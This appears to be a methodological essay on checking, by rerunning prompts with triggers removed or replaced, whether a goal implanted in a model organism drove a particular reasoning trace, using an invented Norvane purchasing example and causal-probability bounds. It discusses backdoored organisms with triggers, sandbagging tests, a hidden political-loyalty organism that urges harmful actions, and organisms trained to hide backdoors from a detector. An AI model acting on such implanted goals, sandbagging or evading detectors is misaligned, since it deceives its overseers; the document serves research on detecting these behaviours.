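# Checking by counterfactual resampling whether an implanted goal was active in a given reasoning trace

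## What has to be confirmed about a single reasoning trace

A model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw or goal so that they can study it. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The organism's implanted goal is the goal that the training was designed to give it. This can be as modest as a bias towards one kind of answer.

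Many recipes include a trigger, a feature of the prompt that should switch the implanted goal on. Without it, the model should behave normally. A trigger can be an odd string of characters that nobody would type by accident, or a topic. For *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built organisms with both kinds of trigger, including one that brings up whales when the prompt is about classical music.

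Implanting a goal is useful because it gives researchers a known answer to check against. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it, which let them grade the teams' conclusions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to a measuring method, using model organisms trained to please one particular authority, so the right result is known beforehand. With a new model, nobody knows in advance whose approval it is optimising for, so nobody can tell whether a measurement is correct.

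Known answers are also useful to people who build monitors. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its final answer or action, and a monitor is a model that reads such traces and flags those that show the goal at work. Training or testing a monitor requires many labelled traces, and labelling them takes a lot of work. *OwlSight* (2026), which describes one such monitor, bases each label on the final output when that is enough to decide it, and otherwise on a judgement, made from the full trace, of whether the behaviour shaped the reasoning. The makers of a model organism know which prompts contain the trigger, so they can label every trace from a triggered prompt as positive and every other trace as negative without reading any of them.

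That shortcut relies on a fact about the training to label a single piece of text, and the two can disagree.

### A triggered organism in practice

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, one bias each in answering multiple-choice medical questions. One version leans towards rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another towards low doses when the patient is Asian, and the third towards aggressive treatment when the patient is young.

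In the age version, the trigger is a patient aged 19, 23 or 28. When a training example contains the trigger, the favoured answer is always the most aggressive treatment on offer. Other examples change the patient's age and favour the ordinary answer, which teaches the model to choose aggressive treatment only when the trigger is present. The training covers only answers. Wang and colleagues elicit the reasoning afterwards by asking the finished organism to think step by step, so its manner of reasoning comes from the base model (the model before fine-tuning).

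They then test whether each organism has the intended bias. An age organism passes if it picks the aggressive option on at least 60% of the triggered questions and at most 30% of the untriggered ones. Of 279 candidates, 43 passed, so most attempts failed to produce the intended organism. Even an age organism that passes may choose another option on up to 40% of the triggered questions.

### The Norvane example

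Medical questions are awkward to reason about in the abstract, so a simpler, invented example will help. Developers fine-tune a purchasing assistant to favour the vendor Norvane when the buyer is a government agency. The trigger is a government agency as the buyer. The target action, the one that the implanted goal favours and that a check counts, is choosing Norvane.

Three traces are at hand, all from prompts in which the buyer is an agency:

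- In trace A, Norvane's bid is worse than a rival's, and the assistant chooses Norvane anyway.
- In trace B, which comes from another prompt, Norvane's bid is the cheapest, and the assistant chooses Norvane.
- In trace C, which comes from a second run of A's prompt, the assistant considers Norvane in its reasoning and then chooses a different vendor.

Labels taken from the recipe mark the goal as active in all three traces because the trigger is present in each. Few people who read the traces side by side would be comfortable giving them all the same label.

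### How the recipe's label goes wrong

The trigger may be present while the goal stays dormant. Trace C looks like a candidate, and in real organisms this is common. The classical-music organism that Petrowitsch and colleagues built brings up whales on 79% of held-out prompts about classical music, which leaves about a fifth of the triggered prompts with no whales at all. The figure can be far lower. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on a model trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a phrase about ducks. With the exact phrase from training, it gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time. Anyone who labelled those traces by the trigger alone would be wrong about most of them, at least as far as visible behaviour goes. (A goal can be at work in the reasoning and still lose out in the final choice, which is why trace C is only a candidate.)

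Leakage is the opposite error, in which the goal operates without the trigger. When Wang and colleagues left a stabilising term out of one training method, their gender organisms chose rheumatoid arthritis on about 8% of the questions in which the patient was not a woman, compared with about 2% for the base model. Leaks can also occur when a trigger is broader than its designers intended. In the duck experiment, the reworded phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced misaligned answers 23.8% of the time, more often than the original wording, while prompts with no trigger did so less than 0.2% of the time. A dataset that labelled the reworded prompts "no trigger" would therefore contain false negatives. Petrowitsch and colleagues try to prevent such leaks by including near-misses in their training set, which are prompts about other kinds of music paired with normal answers.

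A target action on an untriggered prompt isn't always a leak, though, because the favoured option is sometimes correct. Wang and colleagues estimate that aggressive treatment is the correct answer in roughly a quarter of their untriggered age questions.

That leads to the error I would expect to be easiest to miss, if only because the trace looks so much like a success.

An ordinary model, with no implanted goal, might have acted the same way. In trace B the label and the behaviour agree, since the trigger is present and the assistant takes the target action, but any competent purchasing assistant might choose the cheapest bid. In the clinical experiments, the untouched base model already picks the aggressive option for about 30% of the young patients. The training recipe also includes such cases on purpose. In half of the triggered training examples the biased option is also the clinically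 correct one, because an organism trained only on wrong answers would lose too much of its medical accuracy. This is less of a concern for trace A, but ordinary models also misread tables of bids.

A more basic problem than these errors is that the organism may never have learned the intended goal. Anthropic's researchers taught their organism, which has no trigger, that reward models (the models that score answers during training) make 52 particular errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and held out the rest. The evidence that it had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models was that it went on to exploit held-out errors too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviour spread to the held-out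 errors when they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained only on examples of high-scoring answers, although the intended goal was the same both times.

Even the successful result concerns the organism as a whole. It is based on many prompts and several unrelated habits, and it does not establish why the model put chocolate in one particular cake.

### Three claims about one trace

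An implanted goal is active in a trace, in the broad sense used here, if it helps produce the reasoning or the action. Dependence is stricter and requires that the action would not have occurred if the trigger, or the goal training, had been absent. For a trace that ends in the target action, it helps to split the label "active" into three claims, because each needs a different check.

**The action depended on the trigger.** For trace A, this means that the assistant would not have chosen Norvane if the buyer had been, for example, a private company with the same needs and the same bids. This can be checked by rerunning the prompt many times with the trigger removed or replaced, and comparing the results with reruns of the original prompt. A single rerun would prove little, because models sample text with some randomness. Traces A and C, for instance, come from the same prompt. Reruns measure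 how often an action occurs under each condition, so they can establish only a limited amount about the one trace on file.

If the assistant drops Norvane when the agency is removed, the implanted goal is only one possible explanation. An assistant without the goal training might also treat public buyers differently, for instance by giving more weight to a vendor's experience with government contracts. In that case, the action would depend on the trigger even though the goal training played no part in it.

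**The action depended on the goal training.** Researchers run the same prompt on a control model, which lacks the implanted goal but is otherwise as similar to the organism as possible. Petrowitsch and colleagues train their control on the organism's prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers to all of them. If the control also tends to choose Norvane on A's prompt, the case for the goal is much weaker, no matter how sensitive the choice is to the buyer's identity.

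This claim can be true even when the choice doesn't depend on the trigger. An organism that has come to favour Norvane for every buyer would choose it with or without the agency, while a control model would not. This is another case of leakage, and a check that varied only the trigger would wrongly suggest that the goal had nothing to do with the choice.

**The written reasoning led from the goal to the action.** This claim matters most to a monitor, which sees only the text, but it is also the claim a training recipe is least able to guarantee. Wang and colleagues took the triggered questions on which their organisms had chosen the biased answer, and had another language model judge whether the written reasoning explicitly used the bias. On average, it did so in 79% of cases for the race organisms, 44% for gender and 9% for age, even though the base model was the same and the training methods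 were broadly the same.

In some of the silent traces, the bias may not have affected the answer, since the base model sometimes picks the aggressive option too. In others, the organism may have based its answer directly on the patient's age and written conventional medical reasoning along the way. The 9% figure does not distinguish between these possibilities.

An explicit mention does not settle the question either. In one of the race traces, the organism picks the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and writes that genetic differences may affect his metabolism. That sentence may have led to the low dose, or the training may have already made the low dose almost certain and the sentence was a justification that changed nothing. Both explanations fit the text equally well, so rereading it more carefully cannot show which is right.

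Researchers can check this claim by resampling from points inside the trace. They keep the prefix, the part of the trace up to a chosen point, and have the model generate the rest many times. If continuations that start just before a sentence about public buyers rarely end with Norvane, and those that start just after it usually do, the sentence is a serious candidate for the step through which the goal influenced the answer. A related test, the transplant, takes a prefix written under one prompt or by one model and continues it under another prompt or with another model. This helps separate the influence of the text from that of the trigger or the training.

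Some of the three claims can be true of a trace while others are false. In trace A, the action could depend on both the trigger and the training even if none of the reasoning in the trace mattered. In trace B, the assistant might reason openly from the buyer's identity to Norvane when the price alone would have produced the same choice. The goal would then be active, but the action would depend on neither the trigger nor the training. Trace C has no target action to explain, so any evidence that the goal was active has to come from its reasoning.

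These distinctions matter to anyone assembling data for a monitor. If every triggered trace counts as positive, the feature that the positives most reliably share is the trigger itself. A monitor trained on Norvane traces labelled this way could score very well by detecting that the buyer is a government agency, and testing it on traces labelled the same way would not reveal the problem.

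## Choosing the action to count and the standard of proof

We can judge whether the choice of Norvane in trace A depended on the trigger by comparing two rates. The triggered rate, p1, is the share of the organism's runs on the original prompt that end in the target action. The untriggered rate, p0, is the same share with the trigger removed or replaced. The attributable share, R = (p1 − p0) / p1, is the minimum share of target actions that depend on the trigger.

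The accuracy of these numbers depends on counting the target action correctly. Counting requires a definition of the action and a scorer, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a run contains it.

### Defining the target action before any run

"Chooses Norvane" is ambiguous for some runs. The assistant may split the order between Norvane and a rival, rank the two equal, or recommend Norvane on condition that it lowers its price. Someone who decides how to count these cases after seeing the results can easily, without meaning to, pick the reading that widens the gap between p1 and p0. So the rule has to be written before the first run and be the same for both versions of the prompt. For trace A, a run could count as "yes" only if the final recommendation names Norvane as the only vendor for the whole order. Split orders, ties and refusals would then count as "no".

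The statistics below also need a yes-or-no answer for each run. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI), a study of how well monitors can read reasoning traces, uses measures such as whether the model picked the answer suggested by a hint in the prompt. Much of the method in this section comes from similar experiments, in which researchers add a hint or other cue to the prompt of a model with no implanted goal. The same arithmetic applies to model organisms, but the effect sizes may differ.

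The rule should refer only to the action. If the scorer also counted runs whose reasoning dwells on public buyers, p1 would partly measure what the model writes, and a high p1 would no longer be evidence about the choice of vendor.

The investigator also needs to decide whether failed attempts count. In some of the tests that Guan and colleagues use, a model has a harmful side task. Their monitors often flagged runs in which the model tried the task and failed, but those runs were originally labeled harmless, so the flags counted as errors. In the Norvane case, a failed attempt would be a run in which the assistant submits an order to Norvane and the ordering tool rejects it.

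A narrow target action is usually better because ordinary behaviour produces it less often. One of OpenAI's tests is for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The prompt warns the model that showing advanced knowledge will stop its deployment and supplies a wrong answer it could give. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed runs from late in one model's training and found that many of the wrong answers differed from the supplied one, which makes them look more like honest mistakes. Counting only the supplied answer would exclude most honest mistakes, but it would also miss a model that sandbags with a different wrong answer.

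Some runs never reach a decision because they hit a length limit or a tool crashes. Dropping them changes what the rate measures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, gives an example from an unrelated test of DNA design. The model passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82%, after the testers set aside two that ran out of time. Out of all 30, the rate would be 77%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying the same exclusion rule to both versions of a prompt does not by itself solve the problem. If agency buyers lead the model to deliberate longer, more of the triggered runs will hit the length limit, and dropping them could raise p1 while hardly changing p0. It is safer to count an unfinished run as "no target action" under both conditions and to report how many there were.

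### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

If the assistant fills in a vendor field, a few lines of code can score the run. If it writes the buyer a memo, the scorer will probably be another language model, and it will sometimes misread the memo. Two error rates describe such a scorer. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of runs without the target action that it wrongly counts, and the false-negative rate, m, is the share of runs with the target action that it misses. When the true rate is p, the scorer reports on average

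observed rate = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states it for language models used as judges.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1 as its illustration, and the same judge would do real damage here. Suppose the organism truly chooses Norvane in 90 of 100 triggered runs and in none of 100 untriggered ones. Among the triggered runs, the scorer catches 81 of the 90 and wrongly adds 3 of the other 10, for a total of 84. Among the untriggered runs it wrongly counts 30. The uncorrected rates of 0.84 and 0.30 give an attributable share of 64%, although the true figure is 100%. The correction recovers the true rates:

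- p1 = (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.9
- p0 = (0.30 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0

When p0 is close to zero, avoiding false positives matters more than catching every Norvane memo. If the scorer's only errors are missed memos, p1 and p0 shrink by the same factor, which cancels out of R. False positives add to both rates, and they distort R most when p0 is low, which is where the evidence for dependence would otherwise be strongest.

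Correction also magnifies sampling noise. The variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of 1 − f − m, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work in epidemiology. For the scorer above, correction makes the variance about 2.8 times as large. The same paper identifies a worse problem. If researchers measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to two models on which the judge performs differently, the corrected comparison can be badly biased or even have the wrong sign.

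Comparing two versions of a prompt is open to the same error. Suppose the trigger has no effect and the organism chooses Norvane 20% of the time with or without it. The scorer misses 10% of those choices in both conditions, but mentions of public contracts raise its false-positive rate to 0.3 on triggered runs, compared with 0.1 on untriggered ones. The measured rates will be 0.42 and 0.26. Correcting both with the average false-positive rate of 0.2 gives p1 = 0.31 and p0 = 0.09, and so an attributable share of 73%, produced entirely by the scorer's errors.

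To guard against this, testers can label a sample of runs from each condition by hand and calculate error rates for each condition separately. They can also remove the buyer's identity from the memo before the scorer sees it.

### Why one trace has no observable counterfactual

Even with perfect scoring, the rates don't fully establish the claim about trace A. That claim is about a single run, in which the buyer was an agency, and any rerun is a different run.

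If you replay the run with the same random seed and change only the buyer, a flipped answer doesn't show that the trigger caused the flip. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains why.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). One way to sample is to lay these probabilities end to end as slices of a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and take the token whose slice contains it. Suppose that on trace B's prompt a single token decides the vendor. Norvane's slice runs from 0 to 0.9 when the buyer is an agency and from 0 to 0.6 when it is a private company. A draw of 0.3 gives Norvane for both buyers, but a draw of 0.7 gives Norvane for the agency and a rival for the private company. The two agency runs can be identical word for word, yet the replay would label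 the first "not dependent" and the second "dependent".

The label also depends on how the software arranges the slices. If Norvane's slice for the private company ran from 0.4 to 1, the draw of 0.3 would flip and the draw of 0.7 would not, even though the model would be the same.

In real traces, which are far longer, the two runs diverge once a single token differs, and later draws are then made from different options. Bürger and colleagues note that an irrelevant change to the prompt can cause this even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Fu and colleagues accept that an experimenter could specify exactly which hidden randomness to hold fixed and then replay it. The result would hold for that specification, but reusing a nominal seed doesn't show that the experimenter has held that randomness fixed.

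### The probability of necessity

The rates can support a statement about a group of runs. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, when both the cause and the outcome did occur. For trace A's prompt, it measures dependence on the trigger as the share of triggered runs ending in Norvane that would have ended differently without the trigger. Epidemiologists and courts want the same quantity when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular case of disease.

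Separate sets of triggered and untriggered runs don't determine the probability of necessity, but they do confine it. To see how, imagine knowing for each run what would have happened under both conditions. For 100 runs on trace B's prompt, with p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.6, these are the most extreme combinations that fit the rates:

| What the run would do | Least dependence | Most dependence |
|---|---|---|
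| Norvane only with the trigger | 30 | 40 |
| Norvane with or without it | 60 | 50 |
| Norvane only without the trigger | 0 | 10 |
| Norvane in neither case | 10 | 0 |

The two columns match the two arrangements of slices above. Both have 90 Norvane choices with the trigger and 60 without it, so we couldn't tell them apart with any number of separate runs. The probability of necessity is the top row divided by 90, which is 33% in one column and 44% in the other.

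The general bounds follow from the same bookkeeping. Runs that choose Norvane under both conditions can make up at most p0 of the total, so at least p1 − p0 must choose it only with the trigger. At the other extreme, runs that choose it only with the trigger can't exceed p1, nor can they exceed 1 − p0, the share that would not choose Norvane without the trigger. Dividing by p1 gives

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1).

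When p1 is larger than p0, the lower bound is the attributable share R. Tian and Pearl show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires further assumptions. Fu and colleagues prove the lower bound again for language-model runs, as a step toward bounding how often a monitor detects the behaviour that a cue caused.

Trace A's prompt produced Norvane in 27 of 30 triggered runs and in none of 30 untriggered ones. With p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0, both bounds equal 1, so at face value every Norvane choice on that prompt depends on the trigger. Trace B's prompt also produced Norvane in 27 of 30 triggered runs, but it did so in 18 of 30 untriggered ones too. Between 33% and 44% of its Norvane choices depend on the trigger, and more runs at the same rates would not narrow that range.

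The width of the range is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, divided by p1. It is zero if the target action never happens without the trigger or always happens with it.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Tian and Pearl require that nothing influences both the presence of the cause and the outcome. Testers satisfy this by setting the trigger themselves, which is an advantage over epidemiology, where people choose whether to smoke. Fu and colleagues add requirements specific to models. The checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the sampling settings and the scoring must be the same with and without the trigger, and every run must start afresh. The settings should also match those that produced the trace on file. Finally, the altered prompt must fairly represent a world without the trigger, which is harder than it sounds.

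#### What monotonicity would add

Monotonicity is the assumption that adding the trigger never turns a run that would have chosen Norvane into one that doesn't. Under this assumption, the third row of the table is zero and the probability of necessity equals R exactly, which is 33% for trace B.

That assumption seems natural for an organism trained to favour Norvane when the buyer is an agency, but rates can't confirm it because it is about every single run. An agency buyer might lead the assistant to apply stricter procurement rules, which could exclude Norvane in some runs even if p1 is above p0. If p0 were reliably above p1, the assumption would be false.

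Guan and colleagues use "monotone" in a weaker sense, for a cue that raises the rate of the behaviour on average, even if it prevents the behaviour in some runs. This is enough to establish that R is a minimum, but not to establish that R is the exact answer. Because the minimum needs no assumption about individual runs, assuming the stronger version adds little, except on prompts like trace B's, where it removes 11 percentage points of uncertainty.

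Knowing more about how the cause works can also narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a way to do this from partial information about the causal structure. To use it here, a tester would have to justify a diagram of how the trigger affects the choice of vendor, but much of what that diagram would show is what the checks are meant to find out.

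#### How much dependence is enough

Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease when it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard, since R exceeds one half whenever p1 is more than twice p0. Trace A's prompt meets that standard easily. On trace B's prompt, p1 is only 1.5 times p0, and even the upper bound of 44% is below one half. At those rates, any given Norvane choice would more likely than not have happened anyway.

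A developer assembling training data may want a stricter standard than a civil court, perhaps a lower bound of 90%. The written plan should include this figure with the definition of the target action, because both are equally easy to adjust afterwards.

A goal can be active even when the probability of necessity is low. Guan and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that answers a four-option question at random. Given a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted answer 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it. When the model is given the hint and picks the hinted answer, it has followed the hint in 94% of cases (0.80 / 0.85). But the probability of necessity is between 71% and 88%, with the upper bound given by 0.75 / 0.85. The 94% is above that bound because it includes cases in which the model followed the hint but would have guessed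 the same answer without it. For an implanted goal, the equivalent cases are those in which the goal was active but the action did not depend on it.

### What zero hits can rule out

The bounds for trace A treated p0 as exactly zero because none of the 30 untriggered runs chose Norvane. But a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs would fail to appear in 30 runs about a fifth of the time, so p0 could still be above zero.

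If the true untriggered rate is u, the chance of seeing no target action in n independent runs is (1 − u)^n. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of u at which this chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. The right-hand column below uses this limit in place of p0 and keeps p1 at 0.9:

| Untriggered runs, all without a hit | Upper limit on p0 | Lower bound on dependence for trace A |
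|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 71% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 97% |

With 30 runs, then, the tester can justifiably claim that at least 89% of the Norvane choices on trace A's prompt depend on the trigger, if p1 really is 0.9. But p1 is also uncertain. The matching lower limit for 27 out of 30 is about 0.76, and using both limits together gives 88%. The result barely depends on how well the tester knows p1, so extra runs are more useful on the untriggered prompt. Four runs without a hit, the number that one labelling rule uses, don't establish that dependence is more likely than not.

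Two more clean runs would raise the 89% bound just past a 90% standard. But adding runs until the bound passes the standard makes the 95% confidence level unreliable, so anyone who wants the option to add runs has to fix a stopping rule in advance.

If the scorer misses some Norvane choices, a result of zero hits is weaker evidence that they are rare. With 10% missed, the upper limit on their rate after 30 runs without a hit rises from 0.095 to about 0.106.

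The estimate for trace B's prompt is uncertain in two ways. With 18 hits in 30 untriggered runs, the 95% upper limit on p0 is about 0.75, so the lower bound on dependence could be as low as 17%. More runs would reduce this sampling uncertainty but not remove the gap between 33% and 44%, which exists because we never see the same run under both conditions.

### The same score for every trace from one prompt

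The untriggered rate, p0, is specific to each prompt. Traces A and B come from the same organism and both end by choosing Norvane, but p0 is 0 for trace A because Norvane's bid is poor in that prompt, and 0.6 for trace B because its bid there is the cheapest. Pooling the two prompts would give p0 = 0.3 and an attributable share of 67%, which are wrong for both prompts.

For the same reason, rerunning whole prompts can't separate two traces that share a prompt and an action. Suppose that in trace A the organism argues that public buyers need a vendor with Norvane's record, while in another trace from the same prompt it misreads the table of bids, concludes that Norvane is cheapest and never mentions the agency. Both traces get the same score, at least 89%. If p0 is truly zero, that score correctly measures dependence for both, since without the trigger the organism never chooses Norvane, even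 by misreading. But the two traces are very different examples for a monitor that reads the text.

When p0 is well above zero, the score isn't enough to establish even whether the action in a particular trace depended on the trigger. Of the 27 triggered runs on trace B's prompt that chose Norvane, roughly 9 to 12 depended on the trigger, but we can't tell from the reruns which ones. Labelling all 27 as positive would get more than half of them wrong, and labelling them all as negative would get at least a third wrong. Guan and colleagues conclude that single samples can't be given a causal label unless the base rate is zero, and Bürger and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to distributions of traces.

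A check can tell such traces apart only if it uses their own text, as resampling from a prefix does. Whole-prompt reruns are still important for finding prompts where p0 is so low that almost every target action depends on the trigger. Guan and colleagues similarly advise test designers to use tasks with a low baseline, such as open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. A developer who wants clean positives for a monitor would do better to collect prompts where Norvane's bid is plainly worse, instead of studying the 27 runs on trace B's prompt more closely.

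### Choosing prompts on one set of runs and measuring on another

A developer might collect such prompts by trying a thousand and keeping those with the largest gap between p1 and p0, then report the attributable share for the ones kept. That share will be too high, because some of the gaps will be large by luck rather than because the trigger matters.

Suppose the trigger has no effect on a set of prompts, and the organism chooses Norvane half the time with or without it. With 18 runs per condition, a few prompts will show 12 Norvane choices with the trigger and 6 without it. That looks like an attributable share of 50%, and it passes a conventional significance test. About 3% of such prompts would pass, so a thousand of them would yield around thirty apparent successes. New runs on the same prompts would show no gap on average.

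OpenAI's own evaluations had this problem in a milder form. They originally kept every prompt with an observed effect above zero, a rule that retains about half of the prompts on which the cue has no effect. A stricter test on the same data would remove most of those but exaggerate the effects on the survivors. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released a method they call cross-fit filtering, which works as follows:

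1. Sample 30 runs per condition and split them at random, with 60% for selection and 40% for estimation.
2. On the selection runs, keep the prompt only if p1 − p0 is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. Compute the result from the estimation runs alone, and drop the prompt if the effect there is zero or negative.

Because the estimation runs weren't used for selection, a lucky streak in the selection runs can't inflate the estimates. The change overturned a finding that monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging late in one model's training. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the prompts from that stage qualified, and the apparent decline turned out to be noise from prompts on which the model was hardly sandbagging.

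Reflection AI adopted the procedure for its Beam model, again with 30 responses per condition, using 18 for filtering and 12 for estimation. Its report explains that if testers skip this split, the exaggerated effect overstates how much cue-driven behaviour a monitor should catch, which makes the monitor look worse than it is.

This design is better for estimating averages over many prompts than for judging a single prompt. Even if none of the 12 estimation runs without the trigger contains the target action, p0 could be as high as 0.22. The filter is also unreliable for moderate effects. With true rates of 0.9 and 0.6, trace B's prompt would pass only about 60% of the time. The last step brings back a little of the original bias, because it uses the estimation runs to drop prompts that show no positive effect. For a claim about a single prompt, it is better to report a zero or negative estimate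 than to drop the prompt.

Bürger and colleagues use far more data in their study of how patient attributes and hints affect ordinary models. They take 1,000 samples per condition to select cases and another 1,000 to estimate the effect, and keep a case only if the selection samples show a difference of at least 8 percentage points. When there is no real effect, a difference that large occurs by chance in fewer than 0.02% of cases at worst, compared with 14% with 100 samples.

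Trace A, the recorded trace, was kept because it ended in Norvane, so it can't be included in the runs used to estimate p1. Including it would change the estimate little with 30 fresh runs. But with three fresh runs, none of which ended in Norvane, it would raise the estimated triggered rate from 0 to 25%.

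## Rerunning the prompt with the trigger removed or replaced

A tester could take the trigger out of trace A's prompt by deleting the government agency or by replacing it with a retail chain or something close to an agency, such as a publicly funded museum. Each of these changes gives its own untriggered rate.

The procedure is the same for each version. The tester copies the prompt, edits it, and has the organism generate everything again from the first token, keeping none of the recorded reasoning. The scorer then counts the runs that end with Norvane. The versions differ in the explanations they help to rule out:

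| Version | Edit to trace A's prompt | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The prompt names no buyer | The organism chooses Norvane whoever is buying |
| Matched replacement | The agency becomes a retail chain | The prompt merely lacked a buyer |
| Placebo edit | The agency stays, and another sentence is reworded | Any rewording would have changed the choice |
| Near-miss trigger | The agency becomes a publicly funded museum | The organism responds to something broader, such as public money |
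| Addition | A different prompt, written for a private buyer, gains an agency | The effect is peculiar to trace A's prompt |

### Deletion, replacement and placebo edits

A high rate of the target action when the trigger is present does not show that the trigger caused it because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model organism may have learned to produce the action unconditionally. Deleting the trigger is the most direct test of this, and it works well when the trigger is a stray string of characters. Deletion is harder when the trigger is the buyer, because the assistant may then ask who is ordering or guess, and a tender number elsewhere in the prompt could lead it to guess "government".

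A matched replacement avoids that gap. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses one in an experiment with planted hints. Each hint is a sentence before the question stating that a domain expert chose a certain option. The replacement names a different option but keeps the same sentence structure, length and position. Because the models have to explain a fixed answer, this edit changes both the option named and whether the hint agrees with the answer, so a hint that used to support the answer now contradicts it. Replacing the agency in trace A's prompt could cause a similar contradiction if a later sentence mentions a public tender. The tester would then have to change that sentence too, which makes the edit larger.

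The size of an edit matters because models react to rewording of any kind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase test, the gender swap result would have looked like evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

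The real edit can be compared with a placebo, a paraphrase that keeps the prompt's meaning and changes about the same fraction of tokens. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt is a simpler alternative, and repeated runs of the unedited prompt show how much the answers vary without any edit. When Yang and colleagues applied such baselines to an earlier study of treatment decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The same method did find gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from biographies, so it can still detect real effects.

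Those experiments used ordinary models, and the flip rates count changes in any direction. A check on an organism counts only choices of Norvane, so the random effects of wording should partly cancel over many prompts, but they may not on a single prompt. A paraphrase that keeps the agency might still lower the rate of Norvane choices from 0.9 to 0.6. To support a claim about one trace, the tester needs several paraphrases that keep the agency and several replacements that remove it. If the two groups' Norvane rates overlap, the evidence that the agency matters is weak.

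### Near-miss triggers

Near misses, prompts that contain only part of the trigger, test whether the trigger is as narrow as intended. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model organism that quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. A calm question about Harry Potter is a near miss, and so is an obsessive message about another franchise. The training data included near misses with normal replies. In testing, the model quoted Voldemort in response to every trigger and almost nothing else.

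Other checkpoints were less precise. Early in training, the organism misfired on a significant fraction of prompts without the trigger. Versions trained with an extra penalty to hide the backdoor from a detector fired on 13% to 48% of prompts with the trigger and on as many as 13% of prompts without it. A tester therefore has to run the near-miss prompts on the exact checkpoint that produced the trace.

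A normal reply to a near miss doesn't guarantee that the model processed it normally. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the model organism's internal activations with those of a reference model trained to match it on ordinary prompts. The gap for near misses was about 3.7 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 204 for real triggers. Part of the trigger mechanism may therefore respond to near misses without changing the output.

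When a trigger has two parts, each part needs its own near miss. One family of organisms, made from Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, has a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. These organisms encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions, but only if the user already holds extreme views and the action would benefit that politician. A wrong-condition test keeps the politician and makes the user a moderate. A wrong-principal test keeps the extremist and changes the politician. The table gives the share of held-out conversations in which a judge model found the loyal behaviour:

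| Organism | Full trigger | Wrong condition | Wrong principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 85% | 25% | 7% |
| 7B | 93% | 27% | 6% |
| 7B, trained without counterexamples | 91% | 74% | 18% |
| 32B | 87% | 15% | 0% |

The third organism never saw examples of when to behave normally. A tester who changed only the politician would calculate an attributable share of 80% for it, while one who changed only the user's views would get 19%. Both results are correct, but each is about a different half of the trigger, so a report of the share has to name the part that the tester changed. (The rates pool many conversations, so they describe the organism as a whole and not any one trace.)

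The wrong-condition figures may also include ordinary compliance. The untrained Qwen models, especially the smallest, often gave similar harmful help when an automated auditor pressed them. A control model is needed to distinguish this compliance from the implanted loyalty.

### Adding the trigger to clean prompts

To test the effect of adding the trigger, the tester starts from a prompt on which the organism reliably chooses a rival, then changes the buyer to an agency. Duzan and Stickland (2026) use this design in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* to study how passing remarks sway ordinary models. They record a model's choice between, say, two airlines, confirm that the choice is stable, and then add a remark that pushes against it, such as a criticism of the preferred airline's labour practices. A remark favouring that airline could not cause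 a switch.

Some of Duzan and Stickland's tasks ask for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a choice. For these tasks, they keep a remark only if it shifts the average rating by at least half a point and the shift remains significant after correcting for the number of remarks tested. A similar rule would suit an organism whose target action is a score, such as one trained to overrate Norvane's bids.

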